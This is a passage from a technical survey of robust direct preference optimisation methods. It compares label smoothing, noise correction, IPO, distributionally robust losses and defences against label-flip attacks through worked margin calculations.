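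In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The trained model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising A's probability relative to C's also lowers B's. People prefer B to A, but if comparisons of A with C dominate the dataset, DPO raises $\theta$ and ranks A above B. They show that this happens even with unlimited, error-free data.

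Suppose the dataset in this example compares A with C ten times as often as it compares each of the other pairs. Soft-label DPO then predicts a 60% preference for A over C (the true value is 73%) and a 69% preference for A over B (the true value is 27%). If we add the chi-squared penalty with a radius of 0.1, the loss is smallest at $\theta=0$, where all three margins are zero. This removes the reversal between A and B, but the model learns no preferences, even though none of the three true preferences lies in the zero-target range.

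With a hundred times as many comparisons of A with C, both losses reverse the order of A and B. Soft-label DPO gives A an 86% preference over B, and the robust loss reduces this to 65%. The penalty makes the mistake less confident but cannot correct it, because the model still has no way to raise A relative to C without lowering B.

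## How it differs from label smoothing and noise correction

Label smoothing and noise correction also adapt the DPO loss to unreliable labels. On a hard-labelled pair, label smoothing adds a positive multiple of the margin to the loss, which discourages confidence, while noise correction subtracts one, which encourages it.

### Three terms in the margin

List the labelled winner first, so that the ordinary DPO loss on the pair is $\ell_1$. *Label smoothing* replaces the hard label with a soft one that gives a small probability $\varepsilon$ to the other verdict. Eric Mitchell applied it to DPO in a 2023 note, and the result is known as conservative DPO, or cDPO. Since $\ell_{-1}=\ell_1+m$, the loss is

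$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_1+\varepsilon\,\ell_{-1}=\ell_1+\varepsilon\,m.$$

The label-flip robust loss that Jian and Yang derive adds $\varepsilon\max(0,m)$ when its radius is $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract a term instead. Their method, rDPO, has the loss

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_1-\varepsilon\,\ell_{-1}}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell_1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

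With $\varepsilon=0.1$, smoothing adds $0.1\,m$ and rDPO subtracts $0.125\,m$.

| Margin | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Label-flip robust loss | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 1.927 | 2.127 | 2.377 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.327 | 0.327 | −0.123 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.250 |

Smoothing and the robust loss are identical while the model agrees with the label, so they are both minimised at a margin of 2.20. When the model disagrees with the label, the robust loss equals the ordinary DPO loss, but smoothing gives a lower loss because it treats the label as wrong with probability exactly $\varepsilon$. At a margin of −2, the slope is therefore −0.78 under smoothing and −0.88 under the robust loss. If the label is wrong, smoothing pulls the model slightly less in the wrong direction.

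The difference is larger when the dataset stores repeated votes as separate examples. For the six-out-of-ten pair, smoothing adds $0.1\,m$ for each of the six votes and subtracts $0.1\,m$ for each of the other four, which averages to $0.02\,m$. The best margin is then 0.32, compared with 0.16 under the robust loss. If the votes split evenly, the smoothing terms cancel, but the robust terms leave a penalty of $0.05\,|m|$, which has a kink at zero. Smoothing has no kink, so its best margin is zero only for a tie, not over a range of vote shares.

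Smoothing is still a penalty on confidence, as a rearrangement shows:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_1+\varepsilon\,\ell_{-1}=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell_1+\varepsilon\,(\ell_1+\ell_{-1}),\qquad \ell_1+\ell_{-1}=|m|+2\log\big(1+e^{-|m|}\big).$$

The sum $\ell_1+\ell_{-1}$ is a rounded version of $|m|$. It is almost equal to $|m|$ for large margins but smooth at zero.

### Why noise correction leaves the margin unbounded

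The subtraction in rDPO offsets the effect of random label flips on the average loss. Suppose the first response is truly the winner and the recorded label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The average DPO loss is then $(1-\varepsilon)\ell_1+\varepsilon\ell_{-1}$, so the flips add $\varepsilon m$ to the clean loss. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the average rDPO loss equals the clean loss. At a margin of 2 and a flip rate of 0.1, the rDPO loss is −0.123 when the label is right and 2.377 when it is wrong. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.127, the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label.

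But the clean loss on a hard label has no finite best margin, so the correction restores the problem that the flips had limited. On a single pair, it makes the problem worse, because the ordinary loss flattens out as the margin grows, whereas the rDPO loss keeps falling by at least 0.125 per unit of margin and has no lower bound. If gradient descent acted on the margin directly, the margin would grow linearly with the number of steps instead of logarithmically.

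Disagreement between votes can give rDPO a finite best margin. If a share $q$ of the recorded votes favours the first response, the target probability is

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If six of ten votes agree and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the target is 0.625 and the best margin is 0.51, compared with 0.41 for ordinary DPO. If nine or more agree, the target is at least 1 and no finite margin is best.

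The result also depends on the assumed flip rate. If the true rate is $\varepsilon_0$, the average loss on a pair with a clear winner is

$$\ell_1+\frac{\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

If a developer using noise correction assumes a flip rate of 0.1 when the true rate is 0.2, the average loss has an extra term of $+0.125\,m$, which acts like label smoothing. If they assume 0.2 when the true rate is 0.1, the extra term is $-0.167\,m$, and the average loss has no lower bound, however much data there is. With the robust loss, overestimating the flip rate only makes the model more cautious. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice.

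Their guarantee bounds how far the learned parameters are from the best ones. The error grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so matching the accuracy of DPO on clean data takes about 1.6 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 0.1 and 25 times as many at 0.4. The proof assumes bounded parameters, which rules out infinite margins, and the constant in the bound grows quickly with the largest margin allowed. Allowing margins up to 4.6 makes the main term of the bound about 25 times larger than for margins near zero.

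A loss can correct for noise and still be bounded below. If the model's preference probability is $\sigma(m)$ and labels flip at rate $\varepsilon$, the recorded label has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\sigma(-m)$, and the loss can be the negative logarithm of that probability. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ this loss lies between 0.105 and 2.303, so one badly mislabelled pair can do only limited damage. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss because its average differs from the clean loss. However, its target for repeated votes is the same $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so a biased loss can still lead to the right model. When the votes on a pair are unanimous, still no finite margin minimises the loss, but the loss levels off as the margin grows.

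### Flip rates that vary between pairs

Smoothing and rDPO use one flip rate for every pair. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares that assumption with one in which annotators make more errors on close pairs. An annotator chooses the better response with probability $\sigma(\alpha\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in true reward and $\alpha$ measures how reliable the annotator is. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, labels approach random guesses.

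With $\alpha=1$ this is the Bradley–Terry model. If one pair has a preference probability of 0.6 and another has 0.99, treating the minority choices as errors and correcting for a 10% flip rate would move the first pair's target from 0.6 to 0.625 and leave the second pair with no finite best margin. If people simply disagree, however, 0.6 and 0.99 were already the right targets. A developer using noise correction therefore has to separate mistakes from real disagreement, and tuning the flip rate on held-out labels does not do this by itself.

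*RE-PO* instead estimates the probability that each label is correct. It does this with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables.

### Why opposite signs can both help

The conflict between smoothing and correction had already appeared in research on image classification. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) showed in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* that smoothing adds a multiple of the average loss over all classes, while *backward correction* subtracts a multiple of it. With two classes, backward correction is the formula that rDPO applies to preferences. Backward correction gives an unbiased loss, so smoothing, which changes the loss in the opposite direction, ought to make noisy labels more harmful.

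Their experiments did not support this. They replaced 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with random ones. A network trained on these labels classified 57.1% of clean test images correctly. Light smoothing raised this to 60.7%, and backward correction of the same strength lowered it to 53.9%. But backward correction also beat the 57.1% baseline when they made it much stronger. *Forward correction*, the multi-class version of the bounded loss above, reached 61.3%.

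Smoothing also made the network less likely to memorise false labels. On the mislabelled training images, moderate smoothing cut the network's agreement with the false label from 17.9% to 8.3% and raised its agreement with the true one from 39.9% to 53.0%. Lukasik and colleagues attribute this to shrinkage, in which the added term pulls the weights of a linear classifier towards zero and so limits the influence of individual labels. They leave open how to combine this account with the theory of unbiased losses.

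For preference labels, the two signs correspond to different states of knowledge. Suppose we know only a pair's label, and before seeing it we thought either response equally likely to be better. With a flip rate of 0.1, the label is right with probability 0.9, so the expected clean loss given that label is $0.9\,\ell_1+0.1\,\ell_{-1}$, which is the smoothed loss. Suppose instead that a thousand pairs are so alike that the model must give them all the same margin, and the first response is truly better in every one. About 900 labels are right, so ordinary DPO already has a target of 0.9. Smoothing lowers this to 0.82, whereas rDPO raises it to the clean value of 1.

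A model that can fit each label separately is closer to the first case, and one that learns only broad patterns is closer to the second. Training length affects which case applies. Lukasik and colleagues trained on CIFAR for about 164 passes through the data, long enough to memorise many labels. Chowdhury and colleagues trained on film reviews for only 1.6 passes, and with 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO did better than ordinary DPO while cDPO did worse. The difference in passes could plausibly explain the contrasting results, but the tasks and measures also differ. Image accuracy depends only on which class ranks first, so lower confidence alone does not reduce it. In the film-review test, the clean labels followed a sentiment score exactly, so there was little benefit in being less confident about them.

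Chowdhury and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b on ordinary dialogue data with no added flips and used GPT-4 as the judge. They report that win rate improved over the starting model by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. They chose $\varepsilon=0.1$ because it worked best for rDPO in a smaller model, and used the same value for cDPO. The comparison therefore does not show how well cDPO's label smoothing would do with its own best $\varepsilon$.

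Light label smoothing gave the best calibration on CIFAR-100. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy was 0.108 with light smoothing, 0.111 without any adjustment and 0.214 with backward correction. Doubling the smoothing raised the gap to 0.156, so reducing confidence too far also harms calibration.

### Soft labels and confidence weights

Soft-label DPO amounts to smoothing with $\varepsilon=1-q$, a different value for each pair, whereas ordinary smoothing gives every hard label the same target.

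Other methods use $q$ to set how strongly each pair influences the model. In 2024 Hiroki Furuta and colleagues proposed *geometric averaging*, which multiplies the margin inside the loss by $2q-1$ to give $-\log\sigma\big((2q-1)m\big)$. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) proposes *confidence-weighted preference optimisation* (CW-PO), which multiplies the whole loss by the same factor to give $(2q-1)\,\ell_1$. In CW-PO, a small language model trained on part of the human labels determines both the winner and $q$, so $q$ is at least 0.5.

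All three losses have the same initial slope, $0.5-q$, at a margin of zero, which is −0.1 for the six-out-of-ten pair. At a margin of 2, the slope is +0.28 for soft-label DPO, which now pushes the margin down, but −0.08 for geometric averaging and −0.02 for CW-PO. Geometric averaging and CW-PO have no finite best margin unless $q$ is exactly 0.5, when the pair has no effect. If the margin could move freely, a CW-PO weight of 0.2 would make the pair take five times as long to reach a given margin as it would under ordinary DPO.

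The relation between CW-PO and soft labels is exact:

$$q\,\ell_1+(1-q)\,\ell_{-1}=(2q-1)\,\ell_1+(1-q)\,(\ell_1+\ell_{-1}).$$

The first term on the right is the CW-PO loss and the second is the rounded penalty on confidence, so CW-PO is soft-label DPO without the penalty. A low weight lets other pairs override a weak preference, but nothing in the pair's own loss opposes a large margin.

This may still be a good way to choose which labels to learn from. Afzali and colleagues found that a model trained with CW-PO, using 30% of the human labels and an annotator of only 125 million parameters, did better than one trained by ordinary DPO on all the labels. They ran each experiment once and measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than the starting model's. This measure does not show whether the margins were justified.

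### IPO's fixed target

Identity preference optimisation, the remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In terms of the margin, it is

$$\left(m-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

Every hard label therefore has a best margin of 0.5, and the loss rises on either side of it. With repeated votes, the best margin is $q-0.5$, which is 0.1 for the six-out-of-ten pair. IPO does not treat $\sigma(m)$ as a preference probability, so these margins are not estimates of log-odds. The shape of the loss limits the margin without any assumption about label errors.

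IPO also shows that noise correction need not produce unbounded margins. Reversing the label changes the squared loss by $2m$, so smoothing at $\varepsilon=0.1$ lowers the best margin from 0.5 to 0.4, while the rDPO formula raises it to

$$\frac{1}{2(1-2\varepsilon)}=0.625.$$

Averaging over flips brings this back to the clean target, since $0.9\times0.625-0.1\times0.625=0.5$. Subtracting a linear term from the logistic loss leaves no finite minimum because that loss flattens out, whereas the squared loss still has one because it grows faster than any linear term.

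### Trimming and reweighting suspect pairs

An attacker may reverse a few labels, choosing those that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that at most $K$ of $N$ labels are false. In a log-linear model, reversing a label changes that pair's gradient by a fixed vector, because the loss changes by $m$ and $m$ is linear in the parameters. A developer can compute the length of this vector before training, without knowing which labels are false. The paper's Trim-K method deletes the $K$ pairs with the longest vectors, and Soft-Trim-K reduces the weights of such pairs gradually.

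Deleting pairs also removes information, and Yang and colleagues bound the two effects together. Without a defence, the attack can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the $K$ largest lengths divided by $N$. Their simplest bound for Trim-K contains this quantity plus further terms, so it cannot show that trimming helps. A tighter version can show this if the remaining pairs have nearly the same average gradient as the full clean dataset. They note that the guarantee does not rank defences, and they found hard trimming most useful when the attack concentrated on the pairs that trimming removes.

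Minimising the exact worst-case loss over $K$ reversals would give a different method from Trim-K. Each reversal raises the total loss by the pair's margin, so the penalty is the sum of the $K$ largest positive margins divided by $N$. This penalty applies to the pairs the model is currently most confident about. Trim-K instead selects pairs by how much their responses differ in features, regardless of what the model has learned, and applies the ordinary loss to the pairs it keeps.

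Some methods are designed to detect suspect pairs during training. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) shift the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin, then give smaller weights to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. Their margin compares average log-probabilities per token and uses no reference model. When they flipped labels in experiments, the flipped pairs tended to receive the smallest weights, but they stress that a large fall in margin does not prove that the label is wrong. Zhu and colleagues weight individual tokens instead, because a rejected response can contain correct reasoning and a preferred one can contain errors.

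### Assumptions and best margins

In this table $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the winner comes first. The rows with $q$ use a preference strength of 0.6, and $c$ is the DPO-PRO coefficient at a chi-squared radius of 0.1.

| Method | Assumption | Loss on the pair | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | The label is correct | $\ell_1$ | No finite value |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | The label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ | $\ell_1+\varepsilon m$ | 2.20 |
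| Label-flip robust loss | The label is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ | $\ell_1+\varepsilon\max(0,m)$ | 2.20 |
| rDPO | Labels flip at random at a known rate $\varepsilon$ | $\ell_1-\varepsilon m/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | No finite value |
| Soft-label DPO | $q$ is accurate | $\ell_1+(1-q)m$ | 0.41 |
| DPO-PRO | $q$ may be wrong by a limited amount | $\ell_1+(1-q)m+c\lvert m\rvert$ | 0 |
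| Geometric averaging | $q$ measures how far to trust the label | $-\log\sigma((2q-1)m)$ | No finite value |
| CW-PO | More confident labels are more useful | $(2q-1)\ell_1$ | No finite value |
| IPO | No model of label errors | $(m-\tfrac12)^2$ | 0.5 |

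## Making the whole dataset or the reward uncertain instead

Methods that use uncertainty sets for labels assume that the prompts and responses in the dataset are the ones that matter. Other methods drop this assumption and take the worst case over which examples occur, what their text looks like, or which reward the labels express. These methods penalise quantities other than $|m|$, and several do little to limit confidence.

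In this literature, the *adversary* means the maximisation over the uncertainty set. An *example* consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. Let $L_i$ be the current model's loss on example $i$, with mean $\bar L$ and variance $V$ over the $n$ examples.

### Reweighting the recorded examples

Users' preferences may differ from those of the people who labelled the training data, by region, by demographic group or because opinions change. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods for this problem. The first, KLDPO, minimises the largest expected DPO loss over all joint distributions of prompts, responses and labels within a KL divergence of $\rho$ from the data. Any distribution that gives probability to an unrecorded example is infinitely far from the data in this divergence, so the worst-case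 distribution can only change the weights of recorded examples.

The worst-case loss has an exact formula with one extra variable, the temperature $\tau$:

$$W_\rho(\theta)=\min_{\tau>0}\left\{\tau\rho+\tau\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/\tau}\right\}.$$

At the best $\tau$, the worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$, so a lower temperature puts more of the weight on the examples with the highest loss. As with any KL ball, the penalty is approximately $\sqrt{2\rho V}$ when the radius $\rho$ is small, so KLDPO approximates a penalty on the variance $V$ only for small radii.

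To avoid searching for $\tau$ at every step, Xu and colleagues fix it in advance and train on the weighted losses. If the code treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, training follows

$$\tau\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/\tau}\approx\bar L+\frac{V}{2\tau}.$$

When $\tau$ is fixed, the radius is no longer constant. The KL divergence of the weights from equal weights is about $V/(2\tau^2)$, so the set is larger when the losses are more spread out. The two problems are equivalent after remapping, because a model that solves the robust problem also minimises the fixed-temperature loss at the $\tau$ that is best for that model, but nobody knows that $\tau$ before solving the robust problem.

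Xu and colleagues report runs on Llama models with temperatures from 0.005 to 0.1. At 0.1, an example whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times its weight. At 0.005, it gets $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the weight. Applying the formula literally at 0.005 would therefore mean training on little more than the example with the highest loss in each batch.

### Variation in loss is not confidence

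Suppose each pair appears once and the model can set every margin freely. Raising one $L_i$ never lowers the worst-case loss, so the model minimises the worst case by minimising each pair's loss separately. The best margins are then the same as in ordinary DPO, where a soft label's best margin is its log-odds and a hard label has no finite best margin.

For instance, if every hard-labelled pair has a margin of 4.6 in favour of its recorded winner, every loss is 0.010. The variance of the losses is then zero, and so is the penalty, even if many of the labels came from votes of six to four. A label-flip penalty with a radius of 0.1 would add 0.46 to the loss on each pair.

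Reweighting gives weak pairs more weight. A model that predicts the right probability has an expected loss of 0.673 on a pair with $q=0.6$ and 0.199 on a pair with $q=0.95$. At a temperature of 1, the worst-case weights are 0.62 for the weak pair and 0.38 for the strong one. If the weak pair has a hard label, the extra weight makes the model fit that label faster. Wrong labels also gain weight. A pair with a margin of 2 against its label gets $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2 in favour.

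The result changes if the dataset stores repeated votes as separate examples, because the adversary can then shift weight between votes on the same pair. At a fixed temperature, the best margin becomes

$$m^*=\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A temperature of 1 halves every margin, so the six-out-of-ten pair gets 0.20 instead of 0.41. This limits confidence by the same proportion for weak and strong pairs. It creates no zero-target range, and a unanimous pair still has no finite best margin.

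### Total variation and the cost of small batches

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, want a model to keep its performance when prompts differ from those in training. They use total variation, and apply it to both stages of RLHF as well as to DPO. For the reward model and for DPO, the adversary again reweights whole examples. The worst case takes a probability of $\rho$ from the examples with the lowest losses and gives all of it to the example with the highest, so the penalty on the dataset is exactly

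$$\rho\,\big(L_{\max}-L_{\text{low}}\big),$$

where $L_{\text{low}}$ is the average loss over the probability removed. This is an identity, though one mislabelled example can again dominate the penalty.

Their algorithm computes the worst-case weights within each random batch. With 64 examples and a radius of 0.1, the hardest example in the batch gets a weight of 0.116 instead of 0.016. They argue that the robust loss on a batch of size $n$ differs from the robust loss on the full distribution by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log n/n}$.

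This rate cannot hold for every dataset. Suppose that one example in a million has a loss of 1 and the rest have losses near zero. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case loss on the dataset is about 0.1. But with batches of 64, only about one batch in 16,000 contains the hard example, so the average worst-case loss over batches is about 0.000007. Larger batches reduce this gap, but a rarer example would restore it at any batch size. Training on batches therefore solves a milder problem than the one Mandal and colleagues state, which may be an advantage if the rarest examples are mistakes.

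In the second stage of RLHF, the model writes its own responses, so the adversary changes only how often each prompt occurs. The objective averages over all the responses the model might give to a prompt, but the algorithm weights each prompt using one sampled response. A prompt can therefore gain weight just because that response happened to be poor.

### Moving the text of the examples

The second method of Xu and colleagues, WDPO, replaces the KL ball with a Wasserstein ball. The adversary can now alter prompts, responses and labels instead of only reweighting them. The robust objective is again the largest expected loss over the ball, but for a language model it has no usable exact formula. WDPO therefore trains on a gradient penalty:

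$$\bar L+\rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z L_i\|^2}.$$

Here $z$ represents the example. Text is discrete, so an implementation has to take the gradient in a continuous representation such as token embeddings. The formula is the small-radius approximation for a type-2 ball, with an error of order $1/n$ if the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

This approximation ignores label errors. Suppose that flipping a label counts as moving a distance of 1. The type-2 distance squares the distances moved, so a radius of 0.01, one of the values Xu and colleagues used, allows flips on at most 0.0001 of the probability. At a margin of 4.6, these flips raise the expected loss by 0.0005. As the radius shrinks, the effect of flips falls with $\rho^2$ but the gradient term falls only with $\rho$, so the approximation leaves the flips in its error term.

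The gradient penalty does not prevent large margins either. On a hard-labelled pair, the gradient of the loss is $\sigma(-m)$ times as large as the gradient of the margin. If training scales up a margin, its gradient grows in proportion, and the penalty on the pair varies as $m\,\sigma(-m)$. This product peaks at a margin of 1.28 and then falls towards zero, so beyond that point a more confident model has a smaller penalty.

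Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error between the parameters learned from $n$ examples and the best robust parameters in a log-linear model. The bound falls as $n^{-1/4}$ for both WDPO and KLDPO, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis would close this gap. The proof covers the exact worst-case losses, not the approximations used in training.

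### The sign in Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also place a KL ball around the dataset, but their method, Dr. DPO, has the opposite effect on the weights. With a constant $b$ in the role of the temperature, the published loss and the KL worst case are

$$\underbrace{-b\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-L_i/b}}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{b\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/b}}_{\text{KL worst case}}.$$

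To compare them, write each loss as $\bar L+d_i$. The deviations $d_i$ average to zero, so when $b$ is large compared with them, the average of either $e^{-d_i/b}$ or $e^{d_i/b}$ is about $1+V/(2b^2)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\text{Dr. DPO}\approx\bar L-\frac{V}{2b},\qquad\text{KL worst case}\approx\bar L+\frac{V}{2b}.$$

For a given mean loss, variation between examples lowers the Dr. DPO objective but raises a worst-case objective. For two examples with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 and $b=1$, the mean is 0.55, Dr. DPO gives 0.45 and the KL worst case gives 0.65.

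The difference arises in the first step. Wu and colleagues choose the weights that maximise the expected log-likelihood, the negative of the loss. This finds the most favourable distribution in the ball, and the published loss follows from it if the temperature is held fixed. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a variant of the method, gives a clean derivation. The original proof is harder to follow because it adds the divergence term where a maximisation should subtract it. Solving the printed expression would give weights that favour high-loss examples, but the next line of the proof has weights that favour low-loss ones.

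The same slip affects their guarantee. They state that Dr. DPO's loss, plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows, is an upper bound on the loss under an ideal distribution with the correct rankings. But the proof gives an upper bound on the expected log-likelihood, which becomes a lower bound on the loss when the sign is reversed. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore does not guarantee a low loss under the ideal distribution.

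Their toy example has two losses, 0.1 and 1.0, and the second example has a flipped label. At $b=0.1$, Dr. DPO gives the examples weights of about 2 and 0, which Wu and colleagues call a worst-case distribution. The worst case would be weights of 0 and 2, which put all the weight on the higher loss. Kim and colleagues also list Dr. DPO among methods that maximise the DPO loss over a set of distributions, which describes KLDPO but not the published Dr. DPO loss.

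Wu and colleagues designed Dr. DPO for a different problem, limiting the effect of flipped labels. A flipped label tends to have a high loss once the model has learned the general pattern, and ordinary DPO gives such a pair a large gradient. Dr. DPO multiplies this gradient by a weight proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/b}$, which is small when the model ranks the pair against its label. At the default $b=1$, the two factors combine to $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$. This is largest at a margin of zero, and at a margin of $-4.6$ it is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for ordinary DPO. Dr. DPO therefore nearly ignores labels that strongly contradict the model's ranking, which is useful if they are wrong but harmful if they come from a minority or a rare kind of prompt.

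This makes Dr. DPO closer to noise correction than to a penalty on confidence. When the dataset stores votes separately, the best margin for $b$ above 1 is

$$m^*=\frac{b}{b-1}\log\frac{q}{1-q},$$

and for $b$ of 1 or less no finite margin is best unless the vote is tied. The default setting maximises the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels, and on a six-to-four vote this average keeps rising as the margin grows. The table shows best margins for that vote when the model can set the margin freely.

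| Loss | Ten votes stored separately | One soft label, $q=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO loss | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| KL worst case, temperature 1 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Dr. DPO, $b=2$ | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Dr. DPO, $b=1$ | No finite value | 0.41 |
| DPO-PRO, chi-squared radius 0.1 | 0.41 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues deliberately use the tilt towards low-loss pairs. Their model answers each unlabelled question 32 times, treats its most common answer as correct, and builds preference pairs from the responses that agree and disagree with that answer. They set $b$ for each question to twice the share of samples that gave the most common answer, so $b$ is smaller when fewer samples agree.

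Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed margins, a smaller $b$ lowers an upper bound on the size of the update. For example, if the model gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the weighted average of its remaining errors is 0.30 at $b=2$ and 0.25 at $b=1$. A smaller $b$ makes the update more cautious, but it also puts more weight on pairs that the model already ranks as labelled. They acknowledge that this cannot correct the model on questions where its most common answer is wrong.

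### Uncertain prompts and groups

Jian and Yang divide the uncertainty in TPO into labels, prompts and user groups, each with its own radius. After computing the label-flip loss on each pair, they let the adversary shift the embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that represents its text. The two responses stay fixed. A shift $\delta$ costs $\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2$, and the average cost may not exceed $\rho$. Under standard conditions, the worst case for a group of $n$ pairs equals

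$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta}\left[\bar{\mathcal L}_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\right]\right\},$$

where $\bar{\mathcal L}_i(\delta)$ is the label-flip loss after the shift. The number $\gamma$ is the *dual variable*, a price per unit of cost. This is an identity for the worst-case loss, but it offers no simple formula for the penalty.

Searching for the best $\gamma$ at every step is too slow, so Jian and Yang fix $\gamma$ and cap each shift at $\|\delta\|^2\le2\rho$. They then approximate the best shift with a few steps of gradient ascent. With $\gamma$ fixed, the radius $\rho$ can change without affecting how the model trains. Suppose that a loss rises by 1 per unit of shift and $\rho$ is 0.5. The prompt can then move a distance of 1, so the true penalty is 1, and the best $\gamma$ is also 1. If the developer fixes $\gamma$ at 2 instead,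 the prompt moves only 0.5. The objective now overstates the penalty at 1.25, but 1 of this is the constant $\gamma\rho$, which has no gradient. Doubling the radius would not change the shift or the model's update.

Setting $\gamma$ below 1 does no harm in this example, because the cap stops the shift at the right distance. With many prompts, however, the cap prevents the adversary from using most of the budget on the most sensitive ones, which the Wasserstein ball allows. Jian and Yang prove that the learned parameters converge at a rate set by the smallest group. Their theorem fixes $\gamma$ and leaves out the cap, so it doesn't establish convergence to the solution of the original robust problem.

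At the group level, the adversary can move a share $\rho$ of the population between groups. If three groups have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the average loss is 0.53. With $\rho = 0.1$, the adversary moves a tenth of the population from the first group to the third, which raises the average loss to 0.58. When $\rho$ is this small, the penalty is exactly $\rho$ times the range of the group losses. In training, each iteration takes one step towards the worst-case shares instead of computing them exactly. If the fixed constant $\gamma\rho$ differs between groups, it shifts weight towards groups with a higher constant, even when their models perform equally well.

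In one test, Jian and Yang formed six groups by clustering the embeddings of prompts and responses. Protecting against changes in cluster sizes is useful only if the clusters correspond to differences between real users or tasks.

### A worst case over rewards gives the KL penalty

In 2022 Rob Brekelmans and co-authors showed, in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, that the KL penalty in RLHF is itself the result of a worst case. Hold the model $\pi$ fixed and let the adversary subtract an amount $\Delta(y)$ from the reward of each response, subject to

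$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\le1.$$

To find the most damaging change, rewrite the sum as an average over the model's own responses, $\mathbb E_\pi\big[e^{\Delta/\beta-\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})}\big]$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$0\ge\mathbb E_\pi\left[\frac{\Delta}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right],\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]\le\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

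Choosing $\Delta=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ satisfies the constraint and reaches this bound. So for every model, the worst-case expected reward equals the ordinary expected reward minus the KL penalty.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses half the time, the trained model gives the first 90% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. If the rewards are 2 and 0, the expected reward is 1.80 and the KL penalty is 0.37. The worst case lowers the first reward to 1.41 and raises the second to 1.61, so the expected reward falls to 1.43. Raising the second reward increases the expected reward slightly, but the constraint then allows a larger cut to the first reward.

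In this account, a larger $\beta$ allows for larger errors in the reward. The Dr. DPO paper instead links a smaller $\beta$ to greater robustness. Wu and colleagues interpret RLHF as choosing the model with the highest expected reward within a KL ball around the reference model, and they show that a larger ball corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. They call this a form of DRO, but the learner itself chooses the model within the ball, so there is no adversary. They can still be right that a smaller $\beta$ is useful when the reference model is poor, because it lets training move further from that model. A larger $\beta$ limits the damage when the reward is unreliable.

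The constraint also explains why $\beta$ cannot restrain DPO on hard labels. The adversary can lower the reward of a response by at most $-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which is $0.69\beta$ for a response that the reference model gives half the time. This finite reduction cannot offset the infinite difference in reward that a hard label implies.

### A worst case over rewards gives a supervised term

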